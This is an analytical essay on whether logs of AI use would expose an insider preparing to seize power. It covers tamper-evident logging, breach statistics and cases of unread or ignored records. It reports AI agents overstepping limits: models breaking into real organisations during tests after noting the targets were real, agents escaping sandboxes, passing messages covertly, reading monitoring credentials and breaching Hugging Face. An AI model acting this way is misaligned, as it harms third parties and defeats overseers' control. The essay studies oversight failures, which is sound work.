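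When Oliver North and John Poindexter deleted their emails during the Iran-Contra affair, they overlooked the technicians who kept the backup tapes. Someone trying to seize power can't recruit a custodian they don't know about, which is an argument for keeping copies that most insiders have never heard of. But the tapes also had a retention period, and an ordinary reuse cycle would have erased the evidence without anyone trying to destroy it. In January 1989, on the last full day of Reagan's presidency, a federal judge had to stop the White House from erasing its backup tapes before the next administration moved in.

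### Making a change visible

Extra copies and extra approvals make a log harder to destroy. Cryptographers have also developed tamper-evident logs, which let anyone who checks them detect a later change or deletion.

It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the one before. If Lind changes a word in entry 500, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Correcting the copy changes the hash of entry 501, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 502, and so on down the chain.

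Lind could repair this by recomputing every later entry, because the method is public. The chain protects the log only if somebody outside her reach has kept a recent hash to compare with hers. That person needs to keep only this short string, not the log. In 1995, Surety, a company founded by the inventors of a digital time-stamping method, began printing such a hash in the *New York Times* every week. Surety could not alter the copies held in libraries, so anyone could use them to detect later changes to its records.

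To confirm that one entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, a reader may have to recompute hundreds of thousands of hashes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with eight entries, the program first hashes each entry, giving *h1* to *h8*. It then hashes these in pairs to give *h12*, *h34*, *h56* and *h78*, and hashes those in pairs to give *h1234* and *h5678*. Finally, it hashes these two together to give the root, a single hash that depends on every entry.

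Suppose a regulator holds the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is really in the log. The regulator needs the entry and three hashes from the custodian:

1. The regulator hashes entry 3 to get *h3*, and combines it with *h4* from the custodian to get *h34*.
2. Combining that with *h12* gives *h1234*.
3. Combining that with *h5678* gives the root, which should match the one the regulator already holds.

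If someone has altered entry 3, the last result will not match. The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes. At the usual 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, about as much as a hundred words of plain text.

The regulator can also use a consistency proof to check that no entry has been removed or rewritten since the last visit. If the log had four entries at that visit, the regulator noted the root *h1234*. Once the log has eight entries, the custodian supplies *h5678*, and the regulator checks that *h1234* and *h5678* combine into the new root. If anyone had changed the first four entries, they would not combine into that root. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

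A dishonest custodian can now deceive readers only by keeping two logs, showing the regulator one without Maddox's requests and everyone else the full one. Each log has its own root and passes every test, so the deception is detectable only if two readers compare roots. Designers therefore add witnesses, outside parties who sign each new root after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. Readers accept only a root with enough signatures.

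To get two conflicting roots signed, a usurper must recruit at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses, where *n* is the number of witnesses and *t* is the number of signatures a root needs. The two roots need 2*t* signatures between them, and honest witnesses sign only one version, so at least 2*t* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one corrupt witness is enough. Requiring four signatures raises that to three, and the log can still run with one witness offline. If all five must sign, the usurper must recruit all five, but the log stops if any witness goes offline.

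Witnesses handle only hashes, so they never see anyone's prompts. An AI company could therefore publish the root hash of its usage log without exposing its customers or its research, which removes one common excuse for keeping a log entirely in-house.

Tamper-evident logging cannot restore a missing entry. If Lind erases Maddox's request, the regulator can prove that something is missing but not what it was, and Lind can blame a faulty disk. A tamper-evident log therefore needs a second copy as much as any other log does. Tamper evidence also doesn't show that every request was recorded in the first place. If Okafor exempts Maddox's account from recording, every proof will still check out, because her requests were never in the log. Somebody also has to run the checks and follow up on the results. By Berulis's account, staff at the NLRB noticed the gap in the records without any cryptography,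 but the effort failed when they were told to drop the report.

### A full-scale test on the web

A system called Certificate Transparency already uses tamper-evident logs on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers trust many such authorities, and any of them can vouch for almost any site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google might never have found out, because nobody kept a public list of the certificates that authorities issued.

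Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper of Google published a specification for public certificate logs in 2013. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to these logs, which are Merkle trees that several companies run and anyone can search.

Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates in public logs, also deters authorities from leaving certificates out. Since 2018 Google's browser, Chrome, has rejected new certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them, so most visitors' browsers refuse a certificate if the authority skipped the logs. The equivalent for an AI company would be a model that answers only after it has a receipt from an outside log. But the engineers who built that check would work for the chief executive it was meant to restrain, whereas Chrome's developers don't work for the certificate authorities.

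The tamper-evidence works well. In 2021 a single bit flipped in a log run by the company DigiCert, probably because of a hardware fault. The entries stopped matching the published root, outsiders noticed, and DigiCert stopped adding to the log.

A case of wrongly issued certificates shows how much depends on people reading the logs. In September 2015 an authority belonging to the security company Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not asked for. Google's engineers found it in the public logs and announced it within four days. Symantec said staff had made it during internal testing, dismissed the people responsible and reported 23 test certificates in all. Google's engineers searched the logs again and found more in a few minutes. Symantec then found another 164 certificates for real sites and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Google required Symantec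 to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. After further lapses, Chrome had stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates altogether by the end of 2018.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. The internet company Cloudflare uses that address for a service that looks up website addresses for a large number of people. Someone with such a certificate and control of a victim's connection could have posed as the service and seen which sites the victim visited. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders wrote to tell it. Fina blamed internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

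Cloudflare published an account of why it had missed the certificates. It runs a service that monitors for such certificates, but the software failed to raise alerts for those issued to an IP address. Cloudflare also had not switched on alerts for all of its own domains, because the alerts were too noisy and poorly filtered.

Symantec and Fina made similar mistakes, which were recorded in similar logs. Google was reading the logs unusually closely in 2015 because it had designed the system and was watching for its own name, and it could punish Symantec through its browser, Chrome. Fina attracted less attention, perhaps because Microsoft's software trusted its certificates while Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Two cases can't show how often such errors go unnoticed. But the Fina certificates went unnoticed for a year and a half in a log that anyone could read and nobody could quietly alter,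 even though Cloudflare, the company most at risk, sells log monitoring. Far fewer people would be able to read an AI company's record of its own executives' prompts.

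## How often does anyone read the logs?

Companies rarely publish how closely they read their own logs. Outsiders usually find out after a failure, as with the Fina certificates, when somebody explains why nobody noticed it. The longest-running evidence of this kind comes from investigators whom organisations hire after a break-in.

### What the early breach reports found

In 2008 the telecommunications company Verizon published a report on more than 500 data breaches that its team had investigated over the previous four years. In 82 percent of them, the investigators judged that the victim could have discovered the breach by watching its existing records more carefully. Event monitoring or log analysis helped to discover only 4 percent of the breaches. About three quarters of the victims learned of the breach from a third party, often one that had traced fraud back to the stolen data. In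 63 percent of cases, discovery took months.

Together, the two figures imply that victims who could have found a breach in their records did so about one time in twenty. Whole companies therefore did no better than a single inattentive reader in the earlier arithmetic.

Later reports had similar findings. Goldman's *Security Lapses Aplenty Despite Growing Threats* (2009) reported that monitoring and log analysis had detected five of the 90 breaches in Verizon's next study. Some of those victims owned intrusion detection software but had never switched it on. Bryan Sartin, a co-author of the 2010 report, told Krebs on Security (2010) that in 86 percent of breaches the victim could have read the whole event in its logs. Verizon's press release (2010) put the figure at 87 percent, and SecurityWeek's *Sloppy Security Faulted in Data Breach Study* probably took the number from there. Log analysis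 or review discovered 3 percent of the breaches in that report, according to Fubar Northwest's *We still fail at log analysis* (2013), a personal blog post that compares the reports.

In Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report 2013*, the share of network intrusions found by reading logs was down to 1 percent of 341. Ordinary users who noticed something odd, such as a slow system or a strange email, reported about four times as many. Outsiders discovered roughly 70 percent, and 66 percent went undiscovered for months or longer.

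The drop from 4 percent to 1 percent may not be a real decline, because Verizon changed what it counted. The 2008 figure includes all event monitoring, while the 2013 figure covers only log review and excludes breaches that did not involve a network.

The 82 and 86 percent figures need more caution, because they describe what investigators could find once they knew that a breach had happened and roughly when. Someone who knows which account an intruder used can pick out entries that would have looked ordinary at the time. Michael Janke, who had investigated many breaches, agreed in a comment on TaoSecurity's *Verizon Business Report Speaks Volumes* that the logs could have revealed the breaches he had seen, "if the signal to noise ratio were reasonable". The early reports therefore show that the evidence existed and that hardly anyone found it in time, but not that a diligent reader would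 have found it in four cases out of five.

### Who notices intrusions now

Detection has improved since then. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes figures from its own investigations every year. Its *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that organisations found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52 percent of the 2025 investigations, up from 43 percent in 2024. An outside body told the victim in 34 percent of cases, according to Fixed Intel's news summary of the report. In the remaining 14 percent, the victim presumably heard from the attackers, who have to make themselves known if they want a ransom.

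The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before but down from 146 in 2015. The median was nine days when victims found the intruder themselves and 25 when someone outside told them, according to a summary on longform.social.

These numbers overstate the role of log reading. The 52 percent includes every way an organisation can notice an intruder, from an automatic alert to a puzzled employee, and log reading accounts for an unknown share. The shorter delays may also be partly due to ransomware gangs, who now finish their attacks quickly and then announce them.

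Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage, and the same for North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT workers' position is closer to a usurper's. They log in with accounts their employer gave them and do work that it asked for, so their log entries look like everyone else's. These medians cover only detected cases, so the real figures are probably longer.

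How long logs are kept matters more when intrusions are detected late. Kutscher mentions malware that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, by which time a 90-day log no longer shows how the intruder got in. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who hide in network equipment that lacks the usual monitoring, where there may be few logs to read.

### What these samples leave out

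Verizon and Mandiant study intrusions that happened. If an administrator notices a stranger's login in a log and closes the account before any data is stolen, the company has no reason to call in investigators, and the case never enters the statistics. The statistics also omit would-be intruders who stayed away for fear of the logs.

Breach reports could greatly understate how often log review catches intruders if they leave out attacks that were stopped early. Suppose intruders attack 1,000 companies, and people reading logs stop 600 of the attacks before they do any harm. Investigators study the other 400 and find that log review discovered 4 percent of them, or 16. The published figure would be 4 percent, although log readers had caught 616 of the 1,000. The figure could also be 4 percent if log readers had stopped nobody beforehand, so it can't be used to work out how many attacks they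 prevented.

The samples also omit intrusions that nobody ever discovered, all of which log readers missed. This bias runs the other way, so the reported share could be too low or too high. The reports do show that many organisations had the evidence for months and did not use it.

A second problem with the samples is that most of these intruders were outsiders, whereas a usurper would be an insider. In Verizon's 2008 report, outsiders played a part in 73 percent of breaches and insiders in 18 percent. Privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, makes up 3 percent of breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), down from 48 percent in the 2010 report, to which the US Secret Service contributed cases. The drop probably reflects changes in who supplies the cases as well as in what insiders do. Contributors now include police forces, law firms and insurers,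 according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), whose latest cases run from November 2024 to October 2025.

Verizon warned in 2008 that insiders are good at keeping their activities secret. Of the insiders it identified, half were IT administrators and only 2 percent were executives. Executives may rarely steal data, but they also decide whether to hire an investigator, so a breach report will seldom include a case in which the culprit was the person who would have hired one.

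### Why logs go unread

One reason logs go unread is the number of entries. Suppose 2,000 employees of Maddox's company each send 100 prompts a day to its internal models, and a reader needs 30 seconds per prompt. Reading one day's prompts would take about 1,700 hours. Maddox sends 40 suspicious prompts over several months, spread among her ordinary ones.

| What the company reads | Entries a day | Full-time readers | How much of Maddox's preparation they see |
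|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200,000 | 208 | All 40 prompts |
| A random 1 percent | 2,000 | 2 | At least one prompt 33 percent of the time; two or more 6 percent of the time |
| Everything from the 20 people with the widest access | 2,000 | 2 | All 40 prompts, if she is one of the 20 |

Random sampling takes little effort and might be a decent way to find a common fault, but it does badly against a plot that shows up only as a pattern across entries. Reading everything that a few powerful people do takes no more effort and works far better. If companies keep their strongest models for a small circle of insiders, as Stix and colleagues expect, the volume of logs is a poor reason to leave those insiders' entries unread. This assumes that people type their own prompts, and AI agents working on someone's behalf could produce many times more entries.

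Most companies have software that raises alerts and people who check them, rather than people who read every log entry. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch over an organisation's systems, and then interviewed 21 in more depth. The practitioners confirmed that a high proportion of alarms were false and that somebody had to check each one by hand. Many described the work as tedious, and the researchers warned that it can burn analysts out until they stop responding properly.

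The interviews also showed that most of these "false" alarms were what the researchers call benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected what it was built to detect but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Analysts may choose to ignore them. This is a small sample of people describing their own work, so we can't use it to estimate how often analysts dismiss real attacks. But the finding is worrying for anyone trying to catch an insider, whose misuse looks very much like a benign trigger. An analyst who has closed a hundred alerts about managers who had good reasons for their odd questions will probably close the alert about Maddox too.

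A member of Verizon's security team, whom TaoSecurity quotes, said that some staff at the companies in the 2008 study never looked at the logs. Others started, but found them dull, noisy or overwhelming and gave up within a few days or weeks. He was summarising other people's behaviour, but his account fits what the analysts said about themselves.

Cost is another reason logs go unread. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* summarises a Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT leaders at large companies. Half of the organisations discard, or never collect, an average of 86 percent of their logs. Two thirds said managing logs now costs more than it is worth, and a single large company spends almost $2.5 million a year on the tools. Dynatrace sells software for monitoring computer systems and profits if companies conclude that they need a better way of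 handling logs, so its figures deserve some suspicion. Discarding entries is often sensible, because many are repetitive. But the teams that decide what to discard are usually responsible for a budget, and they are separate from the investigators who later need the entries.

Organisations running AI told Dynatrace their log volumes had risen sharply over the past year, so the companies that matter here are probably under the most pressure to trim their logs. Many also said their logs captured only part of what happened inside their AI applications.

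Often, reading the log is nobody's job. Verizon found that in 59 percent of the 2008 breaches, the victim had written security policies but never put them into practice. Krebs on Security quotes an account of companies that rushed to install a software update by the end of the week but had not looked at their logs for months. An update has a deadline and somebody will complain if it is late, but nobody complains about an unread log until there has been a breach. A chief executive who wants the log left unread therefore doesn't need to forbid anyone to read it.

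### Robert Hanssen's searches

The FBI had a log of this kind on one of its own agents. Robert Hanssen worked in counterintelligence and spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. In the 1990s the FBI introduced a computer system for its case files called Automated Case Support. The US Justice Department's inspector general, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities of Robert Philip Hanssen* (2003), described how he searched it for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The FBI's affidavit for his arrest also lists searches for his home address and for "dead drop", a hiding place where a spy leaves packages.

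The FBI's system recorded who searched for what. Hanssen could not erase those records, but he did not need an accomplice to hide them, because the FBI hardly ever reviewed them. His searches went on for years. He came under suspicion only after the FBI obtained a file on him from a Russian source in 2000. Agents then checked the records and found the searches.

These entries were much easier to interpret than Maddox's question about approvals. A counterintelligence agent who looks up his own address alongside Russian espionage cases should at least have to explain himself. Hanssen might have found an explanation that satisfied his superiors. In the early 1990s he had broken into a colleague's computer and shown him a classified document from it, and they accepted that he was only demonstrating how weak the security was. A second strange episode would have been harder to dismiss, but nobody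 had the chance to connect the two.

The inspector general recommended that the FBI run audits to detect employees who use its systems to check whether they are under investigation. Such an audit takes little work, since it needs only a list of staff names and a list of searches. The FBI could have run one at any time, but someone has to think of this sort of check in advance.

### Three months of unread transcripts

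The closest parallel to the logs of someone using AI to seize power comes from the AI company Anthropic. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Anthropic had the complete transcripts, and the earliest incidents date from April, but it did not begin to examine the transcripts until July 23. Two days before that, its rival OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

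The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from there to gain further access. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000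 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real.

The transcripts recorded this in plain English. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", before concluding that it was in a simulation after all. Interpreting a server log might have required an expert, but almost anyone who read these transcripts would have seen a reason to stop and ask.

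Anthropic found all three incidents by July 24, the day after it started looking. They involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a person reading runs at random would almost certainly have missed them. Reading every run for 30 seconds would have taken 1,175 hours, so software presumably did most of the sifting. The search had a precise goal, which was to find out whether any model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

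Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the runs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither of the two attacked organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything. Anthropic did not say why nobody had looked earlier, and one company's account of its own lapse isn't enough to tell how common such lapses are. Technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the delay, however, because the search took about a day once someone decided to run it.

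Searching for a usurper would be harder in two ways. A reviewer looking for the early stages of a coup would have to judge people's intentions from requests that may be innocent, which is harder than checking whether any run reached the internet. Also, when Anthropic looked for misbehaviour by its models, its management supported the search and it was under public pressure from a rival's disclosure. A review of management's own prompts would have to begin without either. Anthropic has since said it will monitor its test transcripts continuously. It was also in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about an outside review with access to all the transcripts.

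## When a reader notices something, what decides whether anyone acts?

Someone can read a log, see that something is wrong, and still not stop it. OpenAI staff saw AI agents getting around their restrictions more than six weeks before such agents broke into Hugging Face. About a dozen people at OpenAI discussed a user's violent messages eight months before she killed eight people. Members of an American airman's unit caught him seeking out secret intelligence four times before the FBI arrested him for leaking it.

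A reader may not act because they don't recognise what the record means, or because they have no duty to report it or no authority to intervene. They may be afraid of the consequences, or loyal to the person whose access was logged. The organisation may also have set its threshold for acting too high.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training new models as agents, AI systems that work through long tasks using software tools. Many of these agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software, and found that they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI also ran the agents through ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's August technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),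 give the dates.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | Training continued |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board and a way through the network | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
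| July 5 | A second alert followed a server crash, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control | Staff took the server offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
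| July 19 | A third alert flagged odd use of the server's credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files matched those missing from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |

On June 27 the responders knew that agents were moving through the network and passing messages through a server not meant for that. They apparently did not see why this mattered. OpenAI has not explained the advice to let the run continue, but an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss as harmless during a hacking test.

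The leaders who handled the July 5 incident had the authority to stop the tests, but according to OpenAI they didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. The people who did know about the board didn't stop the tests. The leaders treated the incident as a broken server, and the team repaired it, reported the flaw to the software's maker and went back to work. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but the agents replaced it within days. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. Preparations to seize power might not either, since a question like Maddox's could be recorded as a breach of IT policy or a matter for her manager.

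The delay also gave the agents time to reach the people and tools watching them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by the time staff stepped in, the agents had been able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Only OpenAI has given an account of who knew what, because the outside investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI is still reviewing its own processes, and the technical report leaves out the reasoning of the staff involved.

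At OpenAI, software that reads the models' written reasoning now pages staff about the most serious alerts at any hour. Under the company's new rules, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company also says it will specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

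An alert had already reached staff two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the 30-minute rule seems a more important change than the new software, which OpenAI claims, perhaps correctly, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents really were moving through the network on June 27, so the alert was correct, and under the new rule staff should have paused the run even if they thought the activity harmless.

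### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios of gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. About a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

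On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* reported that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see in June 2025. This could well be correct, since the attack came eight months later and so probably wasn't imminent in June. Staff may have applied the rule faithfully, in which case the fault lay in a threshold that a dangerous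 person could stay under until it was too late.

British Columbia disputes that the decision was so innocent, and sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province alleges that reviewers had concluded that Van Rootselaar posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that leadership applied a higher threshold and declined to make one, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI had not yet responded to the allegations in court, though Altman had earlier apologised for not alerting the police. The province has asked to see the chats and OpenAI has refused, according to the Canadian Press story in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, so the public can't judge how alarming they were.

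### The case for a high threshold

A company that reads its users' conversations has good reasons not to call the police often. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use its tools responsibly. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state.

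A little algebra shows what the argument turns on. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person will attack, *b* the harm that a report would prevent if they were going to, and *c* the harm that a report would do if they were not. Reporting does more good than harm when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means whenever *p* is above

*c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose preventing one attack is worth 999 pointless police visits. Reporting someone is then worthwhile if the chance that they would attack is at least 0.1 percent. If 10,000 people describe violent scenarios to a chatbot and ten of them would go on to attack, reporting all of them would send the police to 9,990 harmless people and only just be worthwhile. If the police could prevent only one attack in five, the threshold would rise to about 0.5 percent, and reporting all 10,000 would do more harm than good.

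The figures are invented, but the last one matters to the Tumbler Ridge case. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the killings. The police already had a history of contact with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, so they might have learned little from a call or done little about it. But chats about shooting people could have been the information they lacked.

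The risk of a seizure of power is also a reason to protect privacy. If AI companies handed over users' conversations on slight suspicion, they would be building a surveillance system that a usurper in government could use. This supports a high threshold for sending ordinary people's chats to the state, but it applies much less to the work prompts of a few executives and officials with access to the strongest models. They are using powerful tools on behalf of an institution, and the first response to a suspicion could be a second opinion or a day's suspension, without involving the police. Milder first steps make *c* smaller, so the organisation can take them on weaker evidence.

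### How the threshold moved

OpenAI changed its criteria after the Van Rootselaar decision. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement several months earlier. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. The company did not tell Global News exactly when the change took effect.

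OpenAI's later statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, keeps the phrase "imminent and credible risk" but also includes the more flexible criteria. Reviewers can therefore read the same words as a stricter or looser standard, and outsiders who know only the wording can't tell how much evidence a company would want before acting.

The Canadian government had also pushed for changes. Ministers were disappointed by a meeting with the company two days before O'Leary's letter, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Osman's (2026) *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked Altman to have the company reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI promised to keep revising the rule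 only after eight deaths and pressure from the government. If a threshold for reporting signs of a coup were too high, the coup might remove the government that could have demanded a lower one.

Banning Van Rootselaar's account also had a drawback, because it closed the account that reviewers already knew was worrying. She used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had published her name. Cutting off access would stop a usurper who needs a particular company's best model, but anyone who has another way in can continue without being monitored.

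### Who may make the call

Polsky told BetaKit that OpenAI was not necessarily obliged to tell the Canadian government anything. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology policy, has pointed out that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. Under its policy on government requests, which took effect in January, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only in response to a valid legal demand or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

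Because there was no legal duty to report, the decision fell to the company's managers. Employees who wanted to call the police could argue for it, but the managers had the final say, according to the Wall Street Journal. The number of people who knew is therefore a poor measure of how well the log worked. Twelve readers whose concerns all go to the same managers are in the same position as Varga's five analysts.

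An organisation can also have a clear duty on paper and still confuse the people meant to carry it out, as the US Air Force did.

### Jack Teixeira's supervisors

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. The job gave him access to a top-secret network, though he had no need to read the intelligence on it. He began posting classified information to an online chat group as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

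The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four occasions when members of Jack Teixeira's unit noticed something wrong. Most of the evidence came from what colleagues saw and the rest from written records, but those colleagues faced the same decisions as someone reading a log.

- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, and nobody wrote it down.
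- On September 15 a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had. The supervisor wrote a memo, and the unit told him to stop taking notes.
- On October 25 he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some with what seemed to be top-secret information. The unit ordered him to stop his "deep dives", and there was a second memo.
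- On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. After a third memo and some internal discussion, the squadron gave security officials a heavily toned-down version of events, without the memos.

The security officials, who could have restricted Teixeira's access, took no further action on what they had heard. The inspector general found that three people in his supervisory chain had understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so. The inspector general concluded that if any of the three had reported fully, the leaks might have ended several months earlier. Some of the unit members who knew most about Teixeira's behaviour feared that security officials might "overreact".

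The supervisors do not seem to have known that he was leaking anything, and Stars and Stripes (2023) quotes an Air Force statement that investigators found no evidence that they did. They saw a young man who was too curious about secrets, which is much less alarming to report than a leak. The unit also helped him by encouraging its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings. The inspector general called this practice improper because it made it unclear what the specialists needed to know.

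The rules made it easier for hesitant people not to act. Air Force and Defense Department instructions were inconsistent about whom to tell, and some members wrongly believed that telling a supervisor was enough. Formally disciplining airmen in Teixeira's position required time-consuming coordination with another unit. Supervisors could avoid this by writing an informal memo, which let them feel that they had dealt with the problem. Three memos about Teixeira should have prompted somebody to send them to the security office.

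Warning Teixeira while leaving his access in place may even have helped him hide. According to the inspector general, he reportedly worried that someone would catch him transcribing documents at work, so he began taking them home to photograph. The photographs started around January 2023, after two orders to stop. The warnings may not have caused the change, but they told him that people were watching, which gave him a reason to be more careful.

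The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people over the findings, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. But in 2022, reporting would have meant immediate trouble for the unit's members, while any punishment for silence was remote.

### When the decision-maker is in the log

Teixeira couldn't dismiss his supervisors or write their evaluations, but they still toned down what they knew about him. A reader who finds evidence against the head of the organisation has much more to lose by reporting it. Supervisors may shield a subordinate out of kindness or embarrassment, motives that an employee who dislikes the boss won't have. Still, fear is likely to matter more when the suspect controls the reader's career.

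The threshold formula shows how far an organisation's threshold for wanting a report could be from an analyst's threshold for making one. A coup would do so much damage that an organisation acting for the public should want to hear about even a 0.1 percent chance of one. An analyst deciding whether to report her own chief executive has a higher threshold, because she would suffer most of the harm from a mistake and get little of the benefit of being right. If that harm and that benefit matter equally to her, her threshold is 50 percent. She will then stay silent about every suspicion between 0.1 and 50 percent, including one based only on a log entry like Maddox's, which would put the chance of a plot far below 50 percent.

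In all three cases, the people who decided whether to act were separate from the person or agents under suspicion. OpenAI's leaders gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face, and its managers had no reason to protect Van Rootselaar in particular. They still made poor decisions, or at least decisions they came to regret. If the suspect is the chief executive, the concern may go up the chain to the one person certain to reject it, who then knows which analyst raised it.

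A leader planning a coup may be able to prevent action without rejecting any reports. Organisations set their thresholds for acting in advance, and the leader can approve one that requires a credible and imminent threat. Preparations for a coup could look innocent until the last day, and so never meet that threshold. Analysts who follow the rule in good faith would then close every case without knowing they had helped, so the leader would not need to recruit them.

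A leader can also explain their activity to the reader. Maddox can call an analyst and describe her overdue repair, and a chief executive can say that the matter is confidential legal work. OpenAI's agents couldn't telephone the on-call staff on June 27 to explain why they were moving through the network. A rule that staff must pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes is effective against software that can't explain itself, but an executive might only have to give an explanation within that time.

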